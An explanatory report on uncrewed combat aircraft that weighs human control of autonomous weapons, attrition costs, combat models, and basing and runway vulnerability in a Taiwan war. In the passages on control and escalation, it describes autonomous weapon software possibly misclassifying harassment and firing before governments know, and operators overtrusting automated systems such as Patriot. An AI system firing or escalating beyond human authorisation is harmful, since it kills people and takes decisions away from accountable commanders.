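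DARPA tried to measure pilots' trust more directly. It put pilots in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer and recorded their physical responses while the aircraft manoeuvred. A safety pilot in front carried out the AI's commands by hand, but to the pilot in the back, the AI seemed to be flying. The method can detect whether a pilot is anxious or keeps watching the controls, but not whether the AI deserves the pilot's trust.

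People have already died because operators trusted an automated weapon too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. A Defense Science Board study later found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. They could intervene, but they had little time to do so and little reason to doubt what they saw.

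### The case for looser control

Close supervision removes much of the benefit of CCAs. If a person must approve every shot, the number of pilots and their attention limit how many aircraft can fight at once, so each additional CCA adds less. Waiting ten seconds for approval lets an approaching enemy come five kilometres closer. An enemy whose aircraft don't have the same wait may fire first, and one with a good jammer may block the approvals and stop the CCAs from firing at all.

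People also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Software that compared the aircraft's climb, speed and transponder signal with a flight schedule might have done better. Telling military from civilian aircraft is also easier far out at sea in a major war, where airlines have stopped flying, than it is over a city.

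Militaries already accept this reasoning for defence. For decades, warships have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. The directive's exemptions for defensive weapons follow the same logic. But a missile flying straight at a ship is much easier to identify by its behaviour than a distant aircraft is.

### The case for closer control

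Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets, take precautions, and avoid attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential to meeting these requirements. Software may become very good at recognising a type of aircraft, but judging whether destroying it is worth the danger to a town below depends on the battle plan, which the CCA may not have. The law also forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress.

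Assigning responsibility gets harder as the human decision moves further from the shot. Suppose a CCA destroys an airliner after a commander approved an area, a pilot launched the mission and a company trained the network. Each can say that they did their job properly and never chose that target. The presidential memorandum makes commanders responsible, but a court would usually ask what a commander knew or should have foreseen, and a neural network's mistake may be hard to foresee. Coalitions make this harder because allies have adopted different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists three policy standards for human control among Australia's partners.

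Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a war that neither side wanted. In a crisis, a Chinese fighter might fly dangerously close to a CCA as a warning, as one did to an American surveillance plane in 2001 before the two collided. A pilot would probably recognise this as harassment, but software might classify it as an attack and fire, and the other side's software might fire back before either government knew about it. Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame they ran. This result supports the concern, but a single game can't be used to estimate how likely such escalation is.

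An enemy might deliberately cause an accident with autonomous weapons, or exploit one, so that allies withdraw American rights to bases and airspace. In 2026 the Office of Senator Gallego published a letter asking Hegseth whether the Pentagon had assessed such efforts.

Uncrewed aircraft can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down a Global Hawk in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. But this example involves only the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, and it gives no reason to expect similar restraint when one kills someone.

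An air force could reasonably require approval for every shot on a peacetime patrol, when the arguments about escalation are strongest, and allow more freedom over a contested sea once fighting is under way and the arguments for speed are strongest. But if an enemy attacked without warning, the CCAs would still be under their strictest rules on the first day.

### Limits on area, target and time

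In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack.

For a CCA, such a permission might cover only fighters that are using an identified enemy radar, inside a square of sea 50 kilometres on a side, for ten minutes and with no more than four missiles. Commanders can judge the likely consequences of this permission much better than those of a general order to attack enemy aircraft. But an airliner cruising at 250 metres a second flies 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so one that was far outside the square when a commander approved it could be inside before the permission expires. The limit on target type therefore has to protect airliners even if the square was empty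 at the start.

Under Directive 3000.09 this would still be an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, because the software picks individual targets from a class. Approval by group is an easier compromise. The pilot selects a formation and the CCAs divide it among themselves, with permission to attack only those aircraft. The pilot makes one decision instead of four but still chooses the particular targets. This works less well if the formation splits up and mixes with other aircraft, because the CCAs then have to keep track of which jets the pilot selected.

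Some of the Senate bill's safeguards would help more than others. A rule that operators must be able to take manual control would be of little use when the enemy has jammed the link, because a CCA has no pilot aboard to take over. Records of how the software chose each target would help investigators and engineers, but only if the aircraft returned or sent the data back before it was shot down.

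## How losses change the comparison between cheap and expensive aircraft

A cheap aircraft stops being cheap if the enemy shoots it down often enough. If an aircraft costs C and has an attrition rate of p, the expected loss per sortie is:

E = p × C

A $30 million CCA with a loss rate of 10 percent per sortie costs an average of $3 million per sortie in lost aircraft. A $100 million crewed fighter with a loss rate of 2 percent costs $2 million. The CCA's loss rate would have to fall to 6.7 percent to match the crewed fighter's cost. At these prices, an air force can lose CCAs 3.3 times as often as crewed fighters for the same money.

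This average doesn't show how quickly each fleet flies its sorties. For $3 billion, an air force can buy 100 of the CCAs or 30 of the crewed fighters. If every surviving aircraft flies once a day at the attrition rates above, the CCAs will have flown about 650 sorties after ten days and the crewed fighters about 270. After 20 days only 12 CCAs remain, against 20 crewed fighters, but the crewed fighters don't catch up in total sorties until day 55. The cheaper fleet can therefore fly more sorties in a short war, even though its losses cost more per sortie.

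### The pilot and the work done

Losing a crewed fighter may also mean losing its pilot. Training an F-35 pilot costs about $12 million, and American transport regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If every shootdown killed the pilot, these sums would add $25 million to each loss. The crewed fighter's expected loss would rise to $2.5 million per sortie, and the CCA would break even at a loss rate of 8.3 percent per sortie. Many pilots eject and survive, so the average addition is smaller. But governments will often pay far more than $13 million to avoid a casualty, and an experienced replacement takes years to train, however much is spent.

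The crewed fighter also does more on each sortie. With that included, the break-even attrition rate for the uncrewed aircraft is:

p(u) = p(c) × (C(c) + V) / C(u) × W(u) / W(c)

Here u means uncrewed, c means crewed, V is the value lost with the pilot, and W is the work done per sortie. An F-35 can carry four medium-range missiles internally. If a CCA carries two, and missiles are a fair measure of work, its break-even rate falls from 8.3 to 4.2 percent.

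This comparison is still unfair to the CCA if it flies in front, where the danger is greatest. An F-35 flying there might have an attrition rate of 5 percent instead of 2. Its expected losses would then be about $1.6 million per missile carried, roughly the same as for a CCA with an attrition rate of 10 percent.

CCAs can also pay for themselves by protecting the crewed jet. Sending two, each with an attrition rate of 10 percent, costs an average of $6 million per mission in lost aircraft. If they halve an F-35's attrition rate from 10 percent to 5, they save an average of $6.25 million in aircraft and pilots. If they halve it from 2 percent to 1, they save only $1.25 million, and the extra missiles they carry must be worth the other $4.75 million. Using CCAs as escorts therefore makes most sense against defences that would otherwise shoot down many crewed jets.

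### A fleet of 500 over Taiwan

*No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance* (Sharp, 2025) applies such rates to a hypothetical fleet of 500 CCAs helping to defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion in the early to mid-2030s. The aircraft fly out, fire their missiles and return at once. Sharp uses two attrition rates from American bombers over Europe in the Second World War, 8 percent for early 1943 and 4 percent for early 1944, and assumes half the chosen rate for sorties away from Taiwan. All 500 aircraft are lost in 23 days at the higher rate, while 41 are left after 30 days at the lower rate.

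Sharp then assumed that the fleet needs at least 200 working aircraft throughout a 30-day campaign, which would require a reserve of nearly 800 on top of the original 500. That figure fits his higher attrition rate. In his scenario each aircraft flies about twice a day, so 200 aircraft would lose about 32 a day at that rate. Even at their full claimed capacity, the two American factories would need more than seven weeks to replace one day's losses.

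At $10 million each, 1,300 CCAs would cost $13 billion. Sharp asks whether the same money would be better spent on fewer aircraft that survive longer, and plots a curve of the possible combinations. The curve shows only how many aircraft the money buys, but it can be extended to show how well they would have to survive. If 200 aircraft are required to fly twice a day for 30 days, they make 12,000 sorties, and every aircraft beyond those 200 can replace a loss.

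| Price of one CCA | Aircraft for $13 billion | Losses that still leave 200 | Highest attrition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,300 | 1,100 | 9.2 percent |
| $20 million | 650 | 450 | 3.8 percent |
| $30 million | 433 | 233 | 1.9 percent |
| $65 million | 200 | 0 | 0 percent |

If the price triples from $10 million to $30 million, the attrition rate has to fall by almost four-fifths, because the 200 aircraft that must remain are a much larger share of the smaller fleet. At $65 million, the air force can't lose any. But a better aircraft might destroy more of the enemy per sortie, and the campaign would then need fewer than 200. Sharp's model has no enemy aircraft in it, so he leaves that question to more detailed models.

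The old bomber loss rates illustrate the arithmetic and show what crewed air forces find hard to bear, but they don't predict losses over Taiwan. At 8 percent per mission, a crew had about a one in eight chance of surviving 25 missions. In October 1943 the Americans lost 60 of 291 bombers in one raid on Schweinfurt, and they then stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escorts. The Mitchell Institute (2021) argued for reusable drones cheap enough to fly where such losses rule out crewed aircraft. An air force with these drones could keep fighting at an 8 percent loss rate for as long as its reserves lasted.

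### Lanchester's laws

So far the attrition rates have been fixed, but they can depend on the size of each force. A larger force can destroy the enemy sooner and so lose fewer aircraft. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two models of this effect. Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft on the two sides, and let a and b be the quality of each side's aircraft, measured by how fast one aircraft destroys opponents.

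The linear law describes a series of duels, or fire spread blindly over an area:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB, with parity when aA = bB

The square law describes a fight in which every aircraft can aim at any opponent, so that the larger side can concentrate its fire:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA, with parity when aA² = bB²

If one side has four times as many aircraft as its rival, each aircraft needs a quarter of the quality of a rival aircraft for the two sides to be equal under the linear law, and a sixteenth under the square law. The price of one $100 million fighter buys 3.3 CCAs at $30 million each. For equal spending to produce equal forces, each CCA would need 30 percent of the fighter's quality under the linear law and 9 percent under the square law.

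The choice between the square law and the linear law can change which side wins. Suppose 40 CCAs, each with an eighth of a crewed fighter's quality, meet ten crewed fighters. Under the square law, the CCAs win and 28 of them survive. Under the linear law, all the CCAs are destroyed and five crewed fighters survive.

### Detection before numbers

Modern air combat may follow neither law, because both assume that the two sides can shoot at each other. A stealthy fighter with a good radar and long-range missiles can fire at an opponent that hasn't detected it. Until the opponent detects the fighter, its own aircraft have an effective quality of zero, so having four times as many of them adds no strength.

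Both laws also treat fire as continuous, whereas fighters carry a few missiles and fire them in bursts. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses Lanchester's laws together with salvo equations to explain why cheap drones make numbers more important. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, devised the salvo equations for ships that fire missiles at each other. In their basic form, side B's losses from one salvo are:

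ΔB = (mA − dB) / h

Here m is the number of accurate missiles each attacker fires, d is the number each defender can defeat, and h is the number of hits needed to destroy one target.

Suppose ten stealthy crewed fighters, each with four missiles, fire first at 40 CCAs, each with two. If half the fighters' missiles each destroy a CCA, 20 CCAs survive, with 40 missiles between them. If the surviving CCAs can't find the fighters, they destroy none. If they can, and 30 percent of their missiles are accurate, they have 12 accurate missiles to use against ten fighters and may destroy them all. But if each fighter can defeat one of those 12 by jamming or manoeuvre, only two get through. A modest improvement in sensors or defences can therefore matter more than another 20 aircraft.

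The CCAs still benefit from their numbers in this example. The crewed fighters have used all their missiles and must go home, while 20 armed CCAs are free to attack the tankers and radar aircraft behind the fighters. To prevent that, the smaller side would need more missiles per aircraft as well as better aircraft.

### Bronk's case against cheap mass

Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at RUSI, a British defence institute, thinks European air forces are trying to buy the wrong kind of mass. In *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones* (2026), he points out that Europe already has well over a thousand modern combat aircraft. He argues that in a war with Russia, European air forces would run out of suitable weapons long before they ran out of aircraft or pilots. CCAs would need weapons too, and paying for them could leave less money to arm the existing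 jets.

His main example is the British F-35B. Its only weapon for ground attack has been a short-range bomb, which is of little use against serious air defences. Buying an American glide bomb will let it carry eight useful weapons against such defences instead of none. Norway's 2023 order for 580 of these bombs, with training and support, was worth up to $293 million, about the price of ten CCAs. That many bombs would fully load an F-35B 72 times.

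Bronk also uses the war in Ukraine to argue that attacking with large numbers of cheap drones is expensive. Russia and Ukraine each send waves of 250 to 500 one-way attack drones a night, and defenders shoot down the vast majority. The simplest drones cost around $25,000, but better ones cost well over $150,000, so a wave of 500 can easily cost more than $35 million. Moving, programming, launching and protecting them also takes thousands of people. For the same money, an air force could fire a salvo of high-end cruise missiles, which have much better warheads and a better chance of getting through.

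RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* says that Ukraine is slowly losing ground despite leading the world in drones. This is weak evidence against drones, because Ukraine faces a larger army and might have lost ground faster without them.

The cost of one-way drones is a poor guide to the cost of a reusable jet that carries guided missiles. Bronk accepts that CCAs could put more weapons and sensors near the enemy for a given level of risk. His argument about weapons applies to them more directly, since the first American CCAs are mainly missile carriers and the missiles are scarce. But he is writing about Europe and Russia. The United States has to plan for a war with China in which it expects to be short of both aircraft and missiles, so it can't solve its problem just by arming existing jets.

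Buying cheap aircraft is only one response to having a small fleet. Bronk, in *Rethinking the Combat Air Survivability Mix Conference*, argued that if air forces can't afford enough fighters to absorb losses, the next generation must be much better at surviving and must help older aircraft survive too.

### Decoys and the missiles they draw

Advocates reply that the enemy uses up missiles even when it destroys a CCA. *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020) describes a "targeting mesh" of many cheap drones that find targets for other weapons. If each drone is cheap enough, an air force could replace losses faster than the enemy inflicts them, until the enemy runs out of interceptor missiles.

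The first night of the 1991 Gulf War is a small-scale precedent. *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles* (Hamilton, 2021) describes how American forces used drones and decoys to confuse Iraq's air defences. Iraqi crews switched on their radars to track the drones and decoys, which exposed the radars to American missiles.

At $30 million, however, a CCA is an expensive decoy. Suppose the enemy fires two $2 million missiles at every target. Destroying a CCA then costs the enemy $4 million, or $8 million if half of these pairs miss, while the American side loses $30 million. If the target is instead a small one-way decoy, which Hamilton estimates would cost $364,000, the enemy spends more than the American side loses. Small decoys, perhaps launched from CCAs that stay farther back, are therefore the sensible way to exhaust an enemy's missiles.

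Losing a CCA can still be worthwhile if the missile that hits it would otherwise have hit an F-35. Sharp writes that the enemy might struggle to tell the two apart and waste missiles on the cheaper aircraft. If one F-35 flies with five CCAs and the enemy picks targets at random, on average one in six missiles will be aimed at the F-35.

The enemy may learn to tell an F-35 from a CCA. A CCA is smaller and has a weaker engine, so its heat and radar reflections differ from an F-35's. Its speed, radio signals and place in the formation may differ too. Every encounter gives the enemy more recordings to compare. If it could recognise the F-35 half the time and had to guess otherwise, the F-35's share of the missiles would rise to 58 percent, from 17 percent with guessing alone.

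Engineers can make a CCA harder to tell apart from a larger jet, for instance by fitting reflectors or transmitters that imitate one. These add to the price and can make the CCA easier to hit. Arming the CCA is probably better, because an enemy can safely ignore a decoy it has recognised, but not an aircraft that is about to fire.

### Reusable aircraft or one-way missiles

If an air force expects to lose a drone after a few flights, it could save the cost of landing gear, maintenance and recovery by building a missile instead. Hamilton compared two small drones for jamming or decoy work, each with a 60-pound payload. The reusable drone would cost $496,000, compared with $364,000 for the one-way version, partly because it needs more range to fly home. It also needs a recovery crew, and Hamilton includes 30 years of crew costs even if there is no war.

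With an attrition rate of 1 percent, the reusable drone becomes cheaper than the one-way drone after about five uses. At 25 percent, it takes about eight. The one-way drone stays competitive through a long campaign only at an attrition rate of around 65 percent. Catching the reusable drone in midair with a transport aircraft raises its cost enough to change which drone is cheaper. Buying both kinds and using the one-way version while defences are strongest saves almost nothing, because the air force still has to pay for the recovery crews.

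Earlier work by Hamilton for RAND, published in 2012, compared a new stealth bomber with cruise missiles fired from a converted airliner. The bomber would cost $600 million, plus $20 billion for development, and carry 20 bombs at $50,000 each. The cruise missiles would cost $2 million each, with two needed per strike. The two options cost the same for a war that lasts D days:

D = 3,797 / I + 5.75

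The bomber is cheaper in any war longer than about ten days at 1,000 strikes a day, or about 44 days at 100 strikes a day. Most of the American air campaigns since Vietnam that Hamilton plotted were long and intense enough to favour the bomber.

The model leaves out losses, but they are easy to add. Each bomber sortie replaces 20 cruise-missile strikes and saves $79 million. The bomber's price is $600 million, so the enemy would have to shoot it down on 13 percent of its sorties to cancel that saving. A $30 million CCA that could deliver two of the same bombs would save $7.9 million per sortie and break even if it were shot down on 26 percent of its sorties, not counting fuel, maintenance and bases.

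Reuse therefore saves money even at attrition rates that no air force would accept for crewed aircraft. In *Low Cost Tactical RPVs*, the RAND analyst Jacobson (1972) expected remotely piloted aircraft to survive no more than 10 to 20 sorties, or an attrition rate of 5 to 10 percent per sortie. He wanted simple, modular aircraft that needed few skilled people to maintain them.

Support is also the main reason to doubt that reusable aircraft will always be the better choice. The Strategist's *The big question over fighter-like drones* (2025) suggests that, because keeping CCAs in operation doesn't look cheap or simple, air forces may do some of the CCAs' jobs with expendable drones, used like ammunition. That could work for jamming and scouting, but it is less promising for air combat, where throwing away an airframe with a radar and two unused missiles would be wasteful.

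### Losses in the war with Iran

The best recent evidence on losses comes from the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, of which 49 were uncrewed, including at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers. The count relies on open sources, not classified damage assessments, as Army Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) noted of an earlier version.

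More than half of the 32 crewed aircraft were damaged but not destroyed, and much of the damage happened on the ground. Enemy fire is known to have destroyed only two crewed combat jets, an F-15E and an A-10. Friendly fire destroyed three more F-15Es over Kuwait, and an uncrewed fighter would be just as exposed to friendly fire.

No official attrition rate exists. AeroXplorer's *The US Has Lost More Than 40 Aircraft in 40 Days* reports nearly 13,000 US Air Force sorties in the first 40 days, probably including flights by tankers and transports. If combat jets flew a quarter of them, the two losses to enemy fire give a rate of about 0.06 percent. At that rate, the expected loss on a $100 million fighter is $60,000 per sortie, less than the cost of flying an F-35 for two hours at roughly $35,000 an hour. Against an enemy with weakened air defences, the cost of losing aircraft therefore hardly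 affects the choice between crewed and uncrewed fighters. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* (2026) leaves attrition out of its forecast because the office expects the effect to be small unless there is a larger war than this one.

A single crewed loss can still be very expensive. When Iran shot down two American planes on 3 April, rescuers recovered one service member while at least one other was missing, Mednick, Toropin and Kim (2026) reported. During the search for the F-15E's crew, American forces had to destroy two of their own MC-130J transports, at roughly $100 million each. They also destroyed four small helicopters during rescue operations. Adding $200 million for the transports to the earlier example would raise a CCA's break-even attrition rate from 8.3 to about 22 percent, before adjusting for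 its smaller payload. A formula that counts only the aircraft and its pilot can therefore omit large costs, although one unusually expensive rescue is no basis for an average.

The Reaper losses support the claim that commanders will risk uncrewed aircraft where they wouldn't risk people. They also show that repeated losses become expensive. A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, about as much as a CCA or more, and the losses came to roughly a quarter of the fleet and over $1.3 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

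The Reaper losses over Iran are weaker evidence of how long a CCA would survive. A small jet would be harder to hit over Iran than the slow Reaper, but it would face far better fighters and missiles over Taiwan. No public count of Reaper sorties exists, so even the Reaper's loss rate per sortie is unknown. The higher number of uncrewed losses also doesn't prove that crewed aircraft survive better on the same mission, because commanders probably gave the Reapers more dangerous missions.

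### Losses over Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have each lost scores of crewed combat jets since 2022. Both now keep most of their jets away from the other side's air-defence missiles and release glide bombs from a distance. This has reduced losses, but it means neither air force can operate freely over enemy territory. A low loss rate can therefore mean that an air force is avoiding the hardest missions. Uncrewed fighters are supposed to make those missions possible again.

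Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones, which are propeller-driven and slower than a Reaper, destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion. The drones became rare over the front once Russia organised its air defences. A RUSI guest commentary that favours large numbers of cheap drones quotes a 2024 warning from Bronk and his colleague Jack Watling that any drone becomes less effective over time. CCAs might likewise have a much higher attrition rate in the fourth week of a war than in the first, unless their software and tactics change as quickly as the enemy's.

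The closest case to a CCA is Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a large, stealthy jet drone designed to fly with crewed fighters. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. The wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground, where Ukrainian specialists could examine it. One loss is too little evidence to estimate attrition rates, but it suggests that losing a CCA can do more harm than the airframe's price reflects, because an enemy that recovers the wreckage may learn how to detect or deceive all the others.

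## Bases, fuel and the number of flights a day

Attrition rates per sortie don't count aircraft that never take off. An air force with 1,000 uncrewed fighters can use only those that have a runway, fuel, missiles and mechanics within range of the fighting. In a war over Taiwan, the distances are long and the few bases are all within range of Chinese missiles.

### How often one aircraft can fly

Sharp, who calculated how fast a fleet of 500 CCAs would shrink over Taiwan, also worked out how often each one could fly. His formula divides the day by the length of one full cycle:

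Sorties per day = 24 / (T + L + G + M)

T is the flight time to the target area and back, L is the time the aircraft loiters there, G is the turnaround on the ground between flights, and M is maintenance, all in hours. Sharp assumes a cruising speed of 500 knots and a turnaround of two hours. The other two terms depend on the flight time:

L = 1.16 × (12 − 3T) and M = b + 0.68 × (T + L)

Here b is one hour at an American main base, which has the best equipment, and two hours anywhere else.

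Sharp assumes that a CCA can reach a target up to 750 nautical miles (about 1,400 kilometres) from its base and return without refuelling. From a secondary base at that distance, the round trip takes three hours, the aircraft can loiter for about 3.5 hours, and maintenance takes 6.4 hours. If the aircraft stays on station as long as it can, each cycle takes 14.9 hours and it flies 1.6 sorties a day. If it fires its missiles and returns at once, the cycle falls to 11.4 hours and it flies 2.1 sorties a day.

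The second figure still includes the 3.5 hours of loitering in the maintenance term, although the aircraft has not loitered. Sharp's published results confirm this reading. He gets 385 sorties a day from about 167 aircraft at Iwakuni, a Marine Corps base in Japan, or 2.3 per aircraft. The formula gives 2.3 for a main base at 750 nautical miles only if loitering is counted in the maintenance term and nowhere else.

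The maintenance term in Sharp's formula is meant to penalise bases close to Taiwan, where Chinese attacks would make it harder to keep aircraft flying. A closer base leaves more fuel for loitering, which increases the maintenance time in the formula. At 400 nautical miles the formula gives 1.9 sorties a day, fewer than at 750. If maintenance time depended only on hours flown, it would give 3.6. The model therefore can't show whether close bases are worth the risk, because Sharp built in a penalty for them.

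The example shows that a CCA spends most of its day on the ground. Experts on a Mitchell Institute podcast suggested that turnaround could take less than 30 minutes, which would raise the sortie rate in the example from 2.1 a day to 2.4. Halving maintenance time would raise it to 2.9, giving as many sorties as adding 39 percent more aircraft.

Only a small part of the fleet can be over Taiwan at any moment. In the example, the aircraft that stays on station spends 3.5 of every 14.9 hours there, so a fleet of 500 would keep about 117 there. Even that estimate is high, because an aircraft at the edge of its combat radius normally has little fuel left for loitering. With one hour of loitering per flight, the number falls to about 47.

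### Supplying 500 aircraft

Sharp spread his 500 CCAs over up to 25 airfields in Japan and the Philippines, with no more than 36 at each in his preferred plan. If every aircraft carried two missiles and returned to base immediately, the fleet could fire more than 2,000 missiles on the first day, leaving losses aside. That is more AMRAAMs than RTX would make in a year at its planned rate. If the aircraft stayed on station, the total would be below 1,500, but they could also scout and jam.

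The aircraft that return at once would burn up to 4.1 million pounds of fuel on the first day, compared with about 2.9 million for those that stay. Flying in the larger amount would take nearly 100 C-130 transports, but the same fuel would fill only about 6 percent of one tanker ship. Getting fuel to Japan is therefore much easier than moving it on to small airfields under attack.

The gap between the two fuel figures is doubtful. Sharp counts a full load of 4,000 pounds of fuel for every sortie, although an aircraft that comes straight home spends less than half as long in the air as one that loiters. If fuel use were proportional to flight time, the quick-return fleet would need about 1.9 million pounds, less than the loitering fleet. It would still need more missiles and more work from ground crews.

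Concentrating aircraft at a few bases produces the most sorties in the model, but it also gives China fewer targets to hit. Sharp found that 36 aircraft per site was a good compromise. With 24 per site, the fleet needs 21 airfields, some of them more than 900 nautical miles from Taiwan. With 36, it fits into the best 14, and sorties to Taiwan rise by 85 to 90 percent. This result depends heavily on his list of airfields. If Japan or the Philippines opened more airfields at a suitable distance from Taiwan, basing fewer aircraft at each might work just as well.

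A site with 36 quick-return aircraft would launch about 74 sorties a day. By Sharp's figures, those sorties would need about 300,000 pounds of fuel, or about seven C-130 loads, and nearly 150 missiles. The site would also need 360 people at the staffing ratio planned for the training unit at Creech, or 72 if two people per aircraft were enough. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 28 such sites.

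Sharp warns against basing decisions about the programme on this model alone. The model leaves out aerial refuelling, crewed aircraft directing the CCAs and any exchange of fire with the enemy. It accounts for attacks on bases only through the closeness penalty, but a real attack could stop all sorties from an airfield.

### Aircraft destroyed on the ground

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a CSIS wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which was played 24 times. Ninety percent of aircraft losses occurred on the ground. The United States and Japan together lost an average of 290 aircraft in the optimistic scenarios and 646 in the pessimistic ones. Many Chinese missiles scatter bomblets over a wide area, so one missile can destroy several aircraft parked in the open.

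Keeping aircraft back was not enough to solve the problem. The American side pushed its aircraft forward most aggressively in two of the pessimistic games, where it lost 774 and 750 aircraft and reached only a stalemate. The most cautious American side lost 392 but did not get a good result either. Guam, the main alternative to bases in Japan, is about 2,800 kilometres from Taiwan, too far for fighters to fly many sorties.

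The 90 percent figure depends on the wargame's rules, because its designers decided how many missiles it takes to cover an airfield. It has some support from the recent war with Iran, where much of the damage to American crewed aircraft also happened on the ground. If CCAs were lost in the same proportions as the aircraft in the wargame, better stealth, tactics and combat software could prevent only some of the 10 percent of losses that happen in the air.

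The simplest protection is a hardened concrete shelter for each aircraft. Cancian and colleagues calculate that China could then no longer destroy several aircraft with one missile full of bomblets. But Walton and Shugart wrote in a study for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American airfields are "generally unhardened and highly vulnerable to small strikes". According to The Japan Times (2025), they warned that China could "neutralize" the aircraft and fuel stores at Iwakuni, the base that produces the most sorties in Sharp's model.

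The more a CCA costs, the stronger the case for sheltering it. Some planners think CCAs are too cheap to need shelters, which is reasonable for a drone costing $3 million. At $30 million each, 36 CCAs parked in the open would be worth more than $1 billion.

### Closing the runways

An aircraft that survives an attack in its shelter still needs somewhere to take off. *Cratering Effects* (2024), from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, models a Chinese campaign against runways and the taxiways that could replace them. American planners require an undamaged strip 5,000 feet long and 50 feet wide for a fighter, and one 7,000 feet long and 147 feet wide for a tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight.

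Futenma, a Marine Corps base on Okinawa, has a 9,000-foot runway and an 8,810-foot taxiway. If China craters a band across the middle of each, no remaining stretch is longer than 4,500 feet, which is too short for the fighters there. Cratering the runway alone grounds the tankers, because the taxiway is too narrow for them. Repair crews need about eight hours to reopen a strip, and China would then fire on it again.

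In the model, this cycle keeps fighters from using American bases in Japan for at least 280 hours and tankers for at least 800. In Guam and the other Pacific islands, which fewer Chinese missiles can reach, the figures are 40 and 96 hours. American and Japanese forces run out of interceptors within the first day. The remedies shorten the closures in Japan a great deal, but some of them require Japan's permission:

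| Measures | Minimum closure to fighters | Minimum closure to tankers |
|---|---|---|
| American bases only | 280 hours | 800 hours |
| Also use Japanese military bases | 88 hours | 232 hours |
| Also use Japanese civilian airfields | 72 hours | 216 hours |
| Dispersal, faster repair and more missile defence | 24 hours | 64 hours |

These numbers could be wrong in either direction. The model assumes that China knows exactly which strips are open and fires at runways until its missiles run out, though it would also want to hit ships, headquarters and parked aircraft. China therefore could not count on causing both the worst runway closures and the worst aircraft losses in the CSIS wargame. But the model also assumes that repair crews work just as fast under fire and never run out of material. The Stimson Center itself estimates that eight missiles hitting a runway could use up a large repair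 kit.

In earlier work, RAND estimated that China could have closed Kadena air base on Okinawa to fighters for four to ten days in 2010 and for 16 to 43 days in 2017. The highest figure would have required China to concentrate on Kadena at the expense of other targets.

CCAs have an advantage here if they can use shorter strips. The number of cuts needed to close a runway is roughly its length divided by the length an aircraft needs, rounded down. At Futenma, China can stop fighters with two cuts, one in each strip, and the same cuts would stop CCAs that need 5,000 feet. It would need four cuts to stop CCAs that need 4,000 feet, and six for those that need 2,500. Repair crews would also have more chances to clear a usable piece.

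A CCA that needs no refuelling could also start flying once the fighter strips reopen, without waiting for the tankers, but the crewed jets it is supposed to work with might not be able to follow. Three of the four most useful airfields in Sharp's study are in southern Japan, about 800 nautical miles from Taiwan, and an F-35A has a combat radius of only about 590 nautical miles on internal fuel. Without tankers, someone other than the F-35 pilots would have to direct CCAs flying to Taiwan from those airfields. Runway attacks could therefore undermine the plan to use CCAs as supporting aircraft even if every CCA survived.

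Taiwan's own air force is in a worse position because cheaper, shorter-range weapons can reach it. The Stimson Center's *Runway Trap* estimates that Chinese missiles could close Taiwan's fighter bases for over two weeks, or for nearly a month if China also used long-range rocket artillery. Dispersal, quick repairs and a large increase in interceptors would reduce the closure to 56 hours.

Faster repair helps Taiwan most in the model, partly because shooting down the rockets is so expensive. A Chinese rocket costs roughly $100,000 to $600,000, and an American PAC-3 interceptor costs about $3.7 million. Defenders who fire two interceptors at each rocket spend at least 12 times what the rocket cost. The Stimson Center would rather Taiwan buy mobile anti-aircraft missiles and drones that need no runway. Most of those drones are much smaller than a CCA, so its argument against fighters also applies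 to uncrewed fighters that need the same runways.

### Spreading out under attack

The US Air Force plans to move small groups of aircraft among many airfields so that China has to spread its missiles more thinly, an approach it calls agile combat employment. Cancian and colleagues found that dispersing aircraft to civilian airfields reduced losses in their wargame. But as more aircraft use a small airfield, it becomes a more valuable target, and it lacks the shelters and air defences of a main base.

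They point to Sweden as a better model. During the Cold War it built its air force around dispersed runways, concrete command bunkers and mobile maintenance teams, rather than adding dispersal to a force designed for large bases. CCAs are new enough for the United States to do something similar if it designs the trucks, loaders and fuel pumps along with the aircraft.

*Logistics While Under Attack* (Gunzinger, 2025) describes a Mitchell Institute exercise that tested how CCAs might operate this way. More than 60 people from the Air Force and industry took part. Three teams chose from 11 hypothetical CCA designs and planned a week of air combat over Taiwan, at first with unlimited supplies. Logistics experts then checked whether the Air Force could deliver what the plans required while China attacked its bases.

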